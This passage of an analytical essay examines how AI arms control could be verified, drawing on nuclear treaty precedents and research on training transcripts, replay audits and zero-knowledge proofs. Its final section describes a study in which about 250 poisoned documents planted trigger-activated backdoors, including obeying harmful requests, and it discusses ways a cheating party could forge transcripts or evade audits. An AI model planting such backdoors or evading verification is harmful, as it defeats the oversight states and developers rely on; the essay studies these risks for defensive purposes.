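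With the invented numbers, this could happen if new software raised the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.9 and the exposure from 3 to 5. Cheating would then have an expected value of −8 instead of −2, so the monitoring would have improved. But the deal would be worth 4 − 5 = −1 to the inspected army, which could walk away or offer fewer records. The deal would survive if offering fewer records brought exposure below 4 and kept detection above one half. The loop is therefore possible but not inevitable. It depends on whether better analysis adds more to exposure than to detection, and Daley has no measurements of either.

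Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, count better sensors among the things that make agreements easier. The two views are compatible. A rival's satellites will photograph a data centre whether or not the state signs an agreement. Signing gives the rival only the extra data the state hands over, including any that helps analysts interpret the pictures.

Daley's main requirement for that data is what he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to receive the finding on compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He cites a study of minimal disclosure that offers a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He doesn't think the study shows that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state, and he calls filterability at that scale conjecture.

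A neutral inspector could, in principle, do the filtering. But each side would have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep spies out, and Iraq had good reason not to trust its inspectors. Rivals seldom use a neutral inspector. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements, and in 58 the parties inspect each other. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes using equipment instead. Taps on the data centre's network would record its traffic, and a separate auditing system would repeat some of the computation and release only the type of result agreed in advance. The design is meant to work without chips that both sides trust, but both would still have to trust the taps and the auditing system.

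### Why a leader might refuse

All of this assumes that both governments would want a deal if it were safe. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject that assumption. They argue that American and Chinese aims for the world order conflict, and that China favours limits because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect American courts and companies to enforce a treaty in the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party to prevent its enforcement in China. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

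They also call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing in the inventory changes. (According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the authors edited it.)

The second argument is strong against a treaty that tries to count "AI weapons", but weaker against Daley's agreement, which covers large training runs without classifying the models they produce. Dodge and Hochberg also claim that computing hours are not suited to inspections or ceilings. Yet the export controls they favour would require Washington to know where chips go and who rents them, and a treaty monitor would need much of the same information. Washington can, however, impose export controls without China's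 consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a researcher, Baker, who thinks that suitable preparation could make verification about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control.

Lamberth and Scharre compare banning all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Those states did agree to restrict some industrial products, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, with mixed success. Lamberth and Scharre think states could similarly prohibit some uses of AI if the rules were clear and verifiable. But their finding that states rarely give up a very useful weapon partly supports Dodge and Hochberg. Governments have largely renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible. If governments see the strongest AI models as they see nuclear weapons, they will be slow to limit them.

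Under the bargaining theory, a deal is possible even if China is inclined to cheat, as critics charge, provided that monitoring reliably detects violations and the other side punishes them. The second condition is a weakness. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank that published Dodge and Hochberg's article, argues elsewhere that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process. In the invented example, if a cheater who is caught loses only 2 instead of 10, the average value of cheating becomes 10 − 12p. Inspectors would then need to catch more than five in six violations to deter cheating, which means more access and probably more exposure.

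The leader's interest in limits depends mostly on how long it expects to stay ahead. Daley concedes that a state which expects a decisive and lasting lead has no incentive to join even his warning system. A state that expects a temporary lead may want to know what its rival is training, and may prefer to settle the rules while it is still in front. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the half-life of the West's control over key AI inputs is five to ten years. That is long enough to make denial attractive, but it suggests that a government planning further ahead should expect China to catch up.

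A method of enforcement is useless if governments don't want an agreement, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out. A study of past agreements in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached them when relations were tense as well as when they were good. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. For the United States and China, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests starting with an exchange of the locations of major AI data centres and updates on what each side's systems can do. The country that is ahead might accept this just to learn how close its rival is.

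A limit on compute would also cause economic losses that the bargaining model leaves out. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as pure expense, so restraint always saves something, and they acknowledge that their model does not capture restrictions on civilian activity. Under a cap on large training runs, companies would lose products and governments would lose tax revenue. If that loss came to 2 in the example, even the deal with the information barrier would fail, since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. Limiting only military uses would avoid most of the loss, but inspectors would then have to distinguish military training runs from civilian ones.

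## What earlier treaties show about data exchanges and inspections

Deals that expose secrets are rare, but Washington and Moscow made several, and for decades they exchanged technical data about the missiles they had aimed at each other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states checked compliance with these and other nuclear agreements. Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest systems for checking American and Russian missiles, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons, though he could not have counted violations that nobody detected.

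### Missile telemetry

The closest precedent for an army handing over its training data is the exchange of missile telemetry. When a country tests a long-range missile, instruments on board measure things like acceleration, temperature and when each stage separates. The missile radios these readings to receivers on the ground or at sea, and engineers use them to judge how well it flew. A rival with a receiver in the right place can also record the readings.

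START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, depended on this data. Some of its rules concerned things that satellites can't photograph, such as how much weight a missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. Analysts could monitor these better with telemetry, according to *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the American Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. Both sides therefore promised, with a few exceptions, not to hide their telemetry, and to exchange recordings of every flight test.

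The treaty's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* required the side that launched a missile to send the other side tapes of everything the missile had broadcast, within 65 days of the test. To make the tapes readable, the sender also had to explain the format, including the number of bits in a word and where each measurement appeared in the stream. It had to name measurements and give the formulas for converting them into physical values only if the other side needed them to work out how the missile accelerated, when its stages separated and when it released its warheads. The tapes also contained the other readings, but the sender did not have to say what they measured. Each side could also encrypt some data about the front end of the missile in tests of retired types and in up to two tests a year of one existing type.

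Each country supplied the other with playback machines and installed them at its own expense. The recipient could complain if a tape was incomplete or unreadable, and the sender then had 30 days to explain or, if possible, send a new copy. Armies that exchanged training data would need similar routine arrangements for file formats and the meaning of labels.

Sending all the data but explaining only the parts needed for the treaty is an attractive compromise, and it would suit some AI records, such as the logs of a training run. It would not protect the tank images, because anyone can understand a photograph without a conversion formula.

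A recipient must also be able to tell whether the data is genuine. Baker notes that states used other means to check the accuracy of telemetry, and that the ban on hiding it made fabrication harder. A missile broadcast its readings and flew past the rival's radar, so a doctored tape might not match the rival's own recordings. Training a classifier broadcasts nothing, so an inspector who receives five million tank images has no independent recording to compare them with and would have to look for evidence in the classifier itself.

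New START, which replaced START in 2011, did not limit the performance of new missiles, so neither side needed telemetry to verify compliance. They kept a small telemetry exchange for openness. The treaty allowed them to exchange data on up to five launches a year, and the side that launched the missiles chose which launches to share. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body, settled on one launch per side each year from 2012 to 2019. A critic writing in The Daily Signal expected Russia to send data from its ageing missiles and withhold data from tests of new ones. The same objection applies to samples of training data if the army that owns the data picks the sample.

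### Declarations and inspections under New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each side declared its totals, including the number of missile warheads at each base. Each also notified the other when it moved a missile or took one out of service. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021), the two sides exchanged 21,727 notifications in the treaty's first ten years, about six a day.

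The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START. Each side could make 18 a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that American deployments had for many years been "laid bare to the other side".

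When inspectors arrived at a missile base, they received a list of how many warheads each missile there carried. They picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could use cloth covers over the warheads as an information barrier, as long as the inspectors could still see how many there were.

Each side could check up to ten missiles a year in this way. Suppose that a fraction f of a country's missiles secretly carried extra warheads, spread evenly across its bases. The chance that ten random picks would find at least one of them is

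1 − (1 − f)^10

Inspectors would have a 65% chance of finding out within a year if one missile in ten had extra warheads, but only about a 10% chance if one in a hundred did. A few inspections can therefore deter large violations but not small ones, which is roughly what Nitze's standard requires.

An army could adapt this to the tank classifier. It would declare a hash commitment for the software on each drone, and inspectors would pick a drone at random and check that its software matched the commitment. A match would be good evidence of what software that drone carried that day. But the army could replace the software almost immediately after the inspectors left, whereas putting extra warheads back on a missile takes time and heavy equipment.

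Inspections under New START stopped in April 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. On 28 February 2023, Russia notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. It also thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The United States could not certify that Russia was complying, but it did not find that the violations threatened American security.

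Satellites and other national intelligence were enough to rule out a large violation, even without Russia's help. They would be far less useful for AI, because satellites can't show what a computer is training. If a rival suspended an AI agreement, the other side would probably lose most of its knowledge of the rival's AI work at once.

New START expired at midnight on 4 February 2026 (European Leadership Network, *Life without the New START Treaty*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently did not respond before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *The Aftermath* also calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory any time soon. In November 2026, the presidents of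 the three countries announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

### Neutron detectors and warhead barriers

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, which looked the same from outside. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. Inspectors could have told them apart by looking inside, but that would have shown them far more than they needed to know. Fujimoto and Benz describe the solution, a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Three warheads produce a different pattern from one, so inspectors learned which type of missile it was and very little about how its warheads worked.

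The detector succeeded partly because the negotiators needed to answer only one question. For the tank classifier, a comparable question might be whether it ever marks a person as a target. But unlike a missile's neutron emissions, a program's behavior may change when inspectors test it.

It is much harder to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, worked on information barriers for this purpose. Their instruments were meant to confirm that a closed container held more than an agreed mass of weapons plutonium. The partners demonstrated prototypes but never put them into service. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier, partly to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help inspect warheads without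 learning to make them.

In 2014, a group led from Princeton proposed comparing each warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through the object and land on a set of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that for a true match

starting count + neutrons measured = the same total in every detector

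A matching warhead gives a flat reading, which contains no information about its shape, while a substitute produces bumps. The method is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, and the group later tested it on arrangements of metal cubes. Inspectors would still have to find a reference warhead they have reason to trust.

Despite about thirty years of work on such barriers, no arms control treaty has yet used one on a warhead. Governments never agreed to the inspections that would have required one, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was technical. For AI, engineers would face the same argument over who builds the device, and its contents would be much more complicated than a neutron counter.

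### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, neither figure came from a technical expert. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the doubtful sites, where they could also have spied. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. Both countries continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

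In her history of nuclear verification, on which Daley draws, Nancy Gallagher treats adequate verification as a political settlement. Technical evidence still matters, because instruments have known limits and measurable false alarm rates. But politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some use that risk to fight the agreement itself. For example, scientists knew that a country might muffle an underground explosion, and both sides of the test ban debate had real science to cite. Opponents assumed that muffling would be easy and said that any possibility of it was disqualifying. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of doing it and the consequences of getting caught.

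A limit on training compute would invite the same dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors had a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared training run at ten times the limit, and a 40% chance of detecting one just above it. Engineers could work out such numbers, but a parliament would have to decide whether 40% is good enough.

Technical experts could at least agree on the data before political negotiations begin. The Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, including trial exchanges of seismic recordings. Negotiators later used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, but its network of some 300 sensor stations is operating. According to Baker, the treaty's verification budget was about $100 million in 2020.

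Daley recommends something similar for AI, with laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists testing what a monitoring system can detect and what information it leaks. He warns that two decades is far too long, and that the seismologists worked within existing arms control institutions. He would start with short rounds of tests, which the two countries could run in parallel or leave to unofficial groups. This seems sensible because neither government would have to promise any limits first. But a test of AI monitoring would need access to someone's computers, whereas seismologists can detect explosions without the testing country's cooperation.

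### Annual returns on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention is the least encouraging precedent, and probably the closest to AI. It has banned a whole class of weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Its members have agreed to submit annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and unusual outbreaks of disease, but they face no penalty if they don't. The reports began in 1987, and in most years since then fewer than half the members have submitted one, although participation has risen more recently.

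The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Daley blames the failure of talks about an inspection system partly on the dual-use problem (a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon) and partly on ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls.

Voluntary reports on military AI would be easy to agree on but weak, because a government could describe its tank classifier, leave out a classifier it wanted to keep secret, and face no further questions.

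Even false declarations can be useful if somebody has the authority to follow them up. Baker points out that they force a cheater to tell more detailed lies. His example is Syria, whose atomic energy commission bought large amounts of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The commission also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA thought was very likely a secret reactor. The IAEA could compare these facts because it had the right to ask for explanations, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body.

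### Baker's two preparations

Baker applies this history to the training of AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which would have verification mechanisms built in. For each obstacle, he looks for a nuclear obstacle that was at least as difficult and that states overcame. For instance, governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have declared their nuclear energy sites, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. He roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost no more than the inspections states already accept to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

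He concludes that states could manage the foreseeable difficulties if they prepared in two ways. The first is to develop secure, affordable methods of inspecting chips that protect the owner's secrets. The second is to set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let states close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

His case for starting small is based on how nuclear inspections grew. IAEA inspectors at first covered only research reactors and later all declared nuclear facilities. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had come close to building a bomb at sites it had not declared. Governments then negotiated a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location, and many states have since accepted it. The agency still relies on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. An AI agreement that covered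 only declared data centres would have the same weakness that Iraq exposed.

Baker's evidence has a selection problem. States agreed to strong verification where it was feasible and they wanted a deal, so those systems are weak evidence about cases where states failed to agree, such as a ban on underground tests in 1963. He acknowledges that governments are probably less willing to pay for verification in AI, because they give AI security a fairly low priority, though he thinks this may change. New START, one of his best examples of a working system, has expired since he wrote.

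The comparison breaks down altogether for files. Nuclear inspectors rely on uranium and plutonium being rare and radioactive, and they check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

stock at the start + arrivals − departures = stock at the end

Removing eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, leaves a shortfall in the inventory. Copying a classifier's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check wouldn't reveal the copy. Serial numbers fail for a similar reason. An inspector who finds a particular missile at one base knows that it isn't at another, but finding a file doesn't rule out copies elsewhere, because every copy has the same fingerprint.

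Nuclear inspectors also have more time to detect a violation. The IAEA typically inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how long a state would need to turn it into a weapon, whereas a copied classifier is ready to use at once. Chips, unlike classifiers, can be accounted for like stock in a warehouse, so Baker's argument is more convincing for the largest models than for a tank classifier that an army can train on a few processors.

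## Experiments on checking exchanged training data

An inspector checking a rival army's tank images can use only the classifier and the record of its training. The inspector wants to know whether the army trained the classifier on these images and whether it used any others. Both sides also need to know whether the images are safe to hand over and to accept. Most of the experiments come from computer scientists worried about stolen models, dishonest contractors or unreliable research, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to rival armies.

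### Retraining the classifier

In Reinhold's check, the inspector trains a new model on the disclosed data and compares it with the army's model. If the army declared a false dataset, the two models should differ.

They will differ anyway. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Even if the army discloses both, small differences will remain because the chips round off their sums, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip happens to add the numbers. These differences build up because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

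Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how far apart two honest runs end up. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, by passing 200 times through CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures. Then they trained it again with the same starting weights and the same order of pictures. The two sets of final weights were almost as far apart as those of two models trained independently, at about 0.96 times the distance. Forcing the chips to calculate in a more repeatable way reduced this ratio to 0.57, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It gave no such reduction with a larger network, ResNet-50.

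The inspector could instead compare how the two models behave on test pictures. But similar scores would be weak evidence, since two different collections of tank pictures may well produce equally good classifiers. The drones may also have been updated to a new classifier by the time an inspector has retrained last week's.

Jia and colleagues also repeated single training steps, and here the difference was only about 0.001. Inspectors can therefore check training fairly precisely by repeating short stretches of it from saved starting points.

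### What a training transcript contains

A training transcript is a record that makes such repeats possible. For the tank classifier, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The army fixes its images, labels, code and settings, and gives the inspectors hash commitments to them.
2. It generates the starting weights and the order of the images by an agreed procedure, so that it can't choose convenient ones.
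3. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the weights at that moment, and commits to each checkpoint's fingerprint. The steps between two checkpoints form a segment.
4. Once the army has handed over the fingerprints, the inspectors draw some segments at random.
5. For each of these, the army produces the images and the checkpoints at either end. The inspectors compare them with the fingerprints, load the opening checkpoint and run the training steps themselves.
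6. They compare their result with the closing checkpoint that the army declared.

In the last step, inspectors have to allow for rounding. One way is to divide the gap by the distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

(distance between replayed and declared weights) ÷ (distance travelled in the segment) < tolerance

Inspectors will accuse honest armies if the tolerance is too tight, but loosening the tolerance too much will make them accept segments in which the army changed something.

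The army must commit before the segments are drawn, or it could prepare only the ones that inspectors will check. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, takes its random numbers from a source such as the next block of a public ledger, which doesn't exist yet when the scientist commits. Rival governments would need a source of randomness that neither controls. *SciCheck* also draws its segments after each pass through the data and lets the scientist delete the rest, which reduces storage.

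### Testing transcripts against cheats

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief who has the final weights might invent a training history to claim ownership, so it is enough if forging the history takes at least as much computation as real training. That is not enough against a dishonest army, which really did train the model, has plenty of computing power, and is willing to use more of it to hide which data it trained on.

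Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on this harder problem, and they mention rival countries as one reason for it. They wanted a cheap test for every segment, because inspectors can afford to replay only a few. Their test relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on similar examples it has never seen:

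memorisation of an example = average error on unseen examples − error on that example

This figure jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, then slowly falls. If the army claims to have used certain images in segment 7, inspectors can look for the jump at the end of that segment.

In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words) from web pages. They saved 18 checkpoints and then simulated several kinds of cheating, including a transcript that joined two separate training runs and one that contained checkpoints no training had produced. The memorisation test detected both. It could also detect segments where the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. Checking 1% of the examples this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting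 any replays. The memorisation effect also appeared in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and was clearer in the larger ones.

The test couldn't detect undeclared additions, because inspectors can't look for traces of an image they don't know exists. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single segment, the memorisation scores looked normal, but the weights had moved unusually far, and a replay confirmed that something was wrong. They concede that a modest addition in a few segments would escape both checks. The method therefore can't rule out a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates.

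All these experiments used language models that saw most of their data only once. Choi and colleagues think the test may need changes for image classifiers, which usually train on the same pictures many times. They exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because nobody can fix the data in advance.

### How many segments to replay

The arithmetic is the same as for the warhead counts under New START. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors replay k at random, recognising every false one, their chance of finding at least one is

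1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The length of the training run hardly affects this figure, so an audit can replay a smaller share of a longer run. Three hundred replays are 3% of a run with 10,000 segments and only 0.03% of a run with a million.

If only one segment in a thousand is false, 300 replays give inspectors a 26% chance of detection, and they would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. When a run has few checkpoints, each replay repeats a larger share of the training. In a run like Choi's, with 18 segments, replaying five would find a single false segment 28% of the time but repeat more than a quarter of the original training.

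The formula covers only the declared run. Suppose the army trains its declared classifier honestly, keeps a perfect transcript, and trains another classifier in a different building. The fraction of false segments is then zero, and

1 − (1 − 0)^k = 0

for every k. Inspectors could replay the entire run and learn nothing about the other building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for collecting evidence of what declared computers do, puts undeclared computers outside its scope. Records of where chips are and how much they have run might expose a large secret run, but a tank classifier needs so little compute that its training could easily escape notice.

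### Replays since 2025

Inspectors from another country would probably use different chips from the army's, which makes the results of honest replays differ more. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) deal with this by comparing gradients, the corrections that training calculates for the weights, instead of the weights. They first ran honest training on ten different graphics processors to measure the normal variation, then treated anything beyond it as cheating. None of their simulated attacks on language, vision and image-generating models succeeded. The system increased the computing required by 14.3%.

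When Su and colleagues reused their limits under changed conditions, they wrongly rejected honest work 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% in the worst case. Those rates sound tiny, but an audit repeats the test many times. If the average rate applied to each segment, 300 replays would produce at least one false alarm with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.00055)^300 ≈ 15%

At the worst rate it would be 96%. A treaty would need a rule for repeating a failed test before anyone announced a violation. *OVIG* also depends on a committee with an honest majority and on contractors who would lose a deposit if caught, and two rival governments have no obvious equivalent of either.

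Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports the best results so far on undeclared data. Their software records every update to the model, with a hash of the data and a compressed summary of the weights before and after, and replays about 1% of the updates. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their main tests, training took at most 19% longer. They detected added, removed and substituted text almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. Choi's method did not reliably detect the additions. Since the record contains every batch of data, a verifier can also check it for a particular item.

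But Liu and Sharma spread their simulated cheating evenly through the training run, which makes it easier for a random check to catch. Their fast version also relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer, and they assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption is reasonable when the trainer is a researcher who wants to inflate a result. But an intelligence service might spend months reverse-engineering the program, so an arms control version would probably need equipment that both sides had examined.

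### Different data, same model

A transcript can be consistent with the weights and still be false, because different batches of images can change the weights in the same way. In each step, the algorithm averages the corrections suggested by a batch, and the corrections from two different batches can have the same average, just as 2 and 8 have the same average as 4 and 6.

Tolerances make it easier to forge a training log. Under the usual definition, given in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a log is valid if every replayed step ends within an agreed distance of the recorded weights. This definition allows more than one dataset to pass. Choi and colleagues cite 2022 work in which researchers forged transcripts for small neural networks to support false claims about the training data.

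Their defence is to derive the training order from the dataset itself. The army hashes every image, combines the hashes into one number, and uses that number to generate both the starting weights and the order of the images. Changing a single pixel changes the whole order. A forger can no longer pick a batch that pushes the weights in a convenient direction, because the forger can't choose when the model will be trained on it. The method also works for a classifier that the army retrains on successive collections of footage, as long as each collection is large enough. Choi and colleagues have not proved it defeats every forgery, though they believe finding a second dataset would be extremely hard.

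The same ambiguity weakens membership tests, which are used to check whether a particular item was in the training set. Suppose inspectors suspect that an army trained its classifier on certain photographs of ambulances. They could test whether it does suspiciously well on those photographs. But it might do well only because it was trained on similar vehicles, or poorly because its memorisation of the photographs has faded. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation declines after its initial peak and is weaker near the end of training. Inspectors with only the finished weights would have trouble proving whether the photographs were used. With a committed record of every training batch, they could look the photographs up, provided that the record is complete.

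### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

The army could give a zero-knowledge proof that it had carried out each training step correctly on the committed data, instead of opening segments for replay. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such proofs are much harder to produce for training than for running a model, because training takes far more computation, involves randomness, and builds each step on the one before.

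The costs are still high. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. At that speed, proving a modest run of 10,000 steps would take

10,000 × 15 minutes ≈ 104 days

Researchers have made more progress with fine-tuning, where a developer adjusts a finished model, often by training only a small add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of the field, reports that proving one such step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of the add-on, so proving 10,000 steps would take roughly two to three and a half days. Checking the proof of a single step is much faster,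 taking about 8 milliseconds on a laptop. These systems were tested under different conditions, so the figures don't show which is fastest. A proof of fine-tuning also doesn't show what data the original model was trained on.

Liang and colleagues' method skips the training steps. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test examples, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. That is fast enough to be practical, but the proof verifies only the model's performance, not its training data.

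*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design. A developer would commit to its calculations as it trained, while taps on the network recorded the traffic between machines. Auditors would then challenge random steps, and the developer would have to prove only those. The paper estimates that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the chips' arithmetic repeatable. It compares this with an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000. The comparison favors the new design a little, because the 2–10% leaves out the cost of producing the proofs.

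Nobody has built the system. Its designers think a working prototype is about 36 months away, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models split into many specialised parts, both of which are important in current AI. It would still suit states, because they could check large training runs without trusting a chip maker to build special hardware.

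### What the images give away

Training images can reveal how an army operates, as well as how good its cameras are. Camera angles indicate how high its drones fly. Backgrounds may reveal where the drones have been, especially if the files still contain times and coordinates. The labels show which vehicles the army wants to find and how finely it can tell them apart.

A rival could learn as much from what is missing from the data. If the collection had 200,000 pictures of an old tank and 40 of its replacement (invented figures), the rival would know to send the replacement. A shortage of winter pictures would suggest attacking in the snow. The rival could work this out without access to the model or great skill. To fix these gaps, the army would have to collect new footage and retrain the model.

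The army might want to blur the backgrounds or reduce the resolution of its images before showing them to anyone, but the altered images would no longer match the committed fingerprints, and training on them would produce different weights. To replay a segment of training, inspectors need the exact originals. Altered images are suitable for a friendly exchange, but inspectors can't use them to verify how the army trained its classifier.

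Replaying only a small part of the training doesn't necessarily protect the rest of the images either. Jia and colleagues worked out how much data inspectors would see if they replayed a share c of each pass and the model made E passes through the data:

share of images seen = 1 − (1 − c)^E

If inspectors replayed a random 1% of each training pass, they would see about 87% of the data over 200 passes (1 − 0.99^200), the number used in the paper's experiment. For a language model trained in a single pass, they would see only 1%. Replaying the tank classifier's training takes less compute but reveals a much larger share of its data.

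Inspectors could check the images without seeing them. MIRI proposes an auditing system, cut off from outside networks, that would replay random samples of committed records. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which inspectors receive only hashes and the data goes into a computer cluster that both sides trust. Lawfare reports that OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has demonstrated privacy-preserving checks with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. One argument for such systems is that people remember what they see, whereas both sides can inspect a program to make sure that it keeps and transmits only the answer. However, the three organisations in the demonstration were cooperating. Rival armies would also worry about hidden radios, altered chips and leaks through the answers themselves.

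Cryptography might eventually let inspectors ask about the contents of a hidden dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer cryptographically commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights were trained on that data, and later answers auditors' questions about them. Inspectors might ask, for example, how many images are labelled "person". A proof of the answer would guarantee that the labels were counted accurately, but not that the army had labelled its images honestly.

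### Poisoned data

The side that receives data also takes a risk, because someone may have poisoned the data by adding examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much data.

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found otherwise (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally without it.

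A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it didn't protect them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens:

420,000 poisoned tokens ÷ 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.0000016

Reading samples of the text would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the collection would contain about 260 million documents. By the audit formula, someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

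Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because it is easy to measure. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They didn't test image classifiers, so their results don't show that 250 doctored photographs would make a tank detector miss tanks. Still, an army that trained a model on a rival's pictures would take a risk it could not easily measure.

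A training transcript doesn't protect against poisoned data. If the poisoned examples are in the declared dataset, replaying the training will reproduce the declared weights, including the backdoor. Inspectors would have to examine the data or test the finished model, and a test reveals a backdoor only if someone happens to try the trigger. An army can avoid most of the danger by inspecting a rival's data on separate computers and never training its own models on it. Allies who pool their footage to build better classifiers can't take that precaution, because they exchange the data in order to train on it.

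## Tests for checking an exchanged algorithm or model

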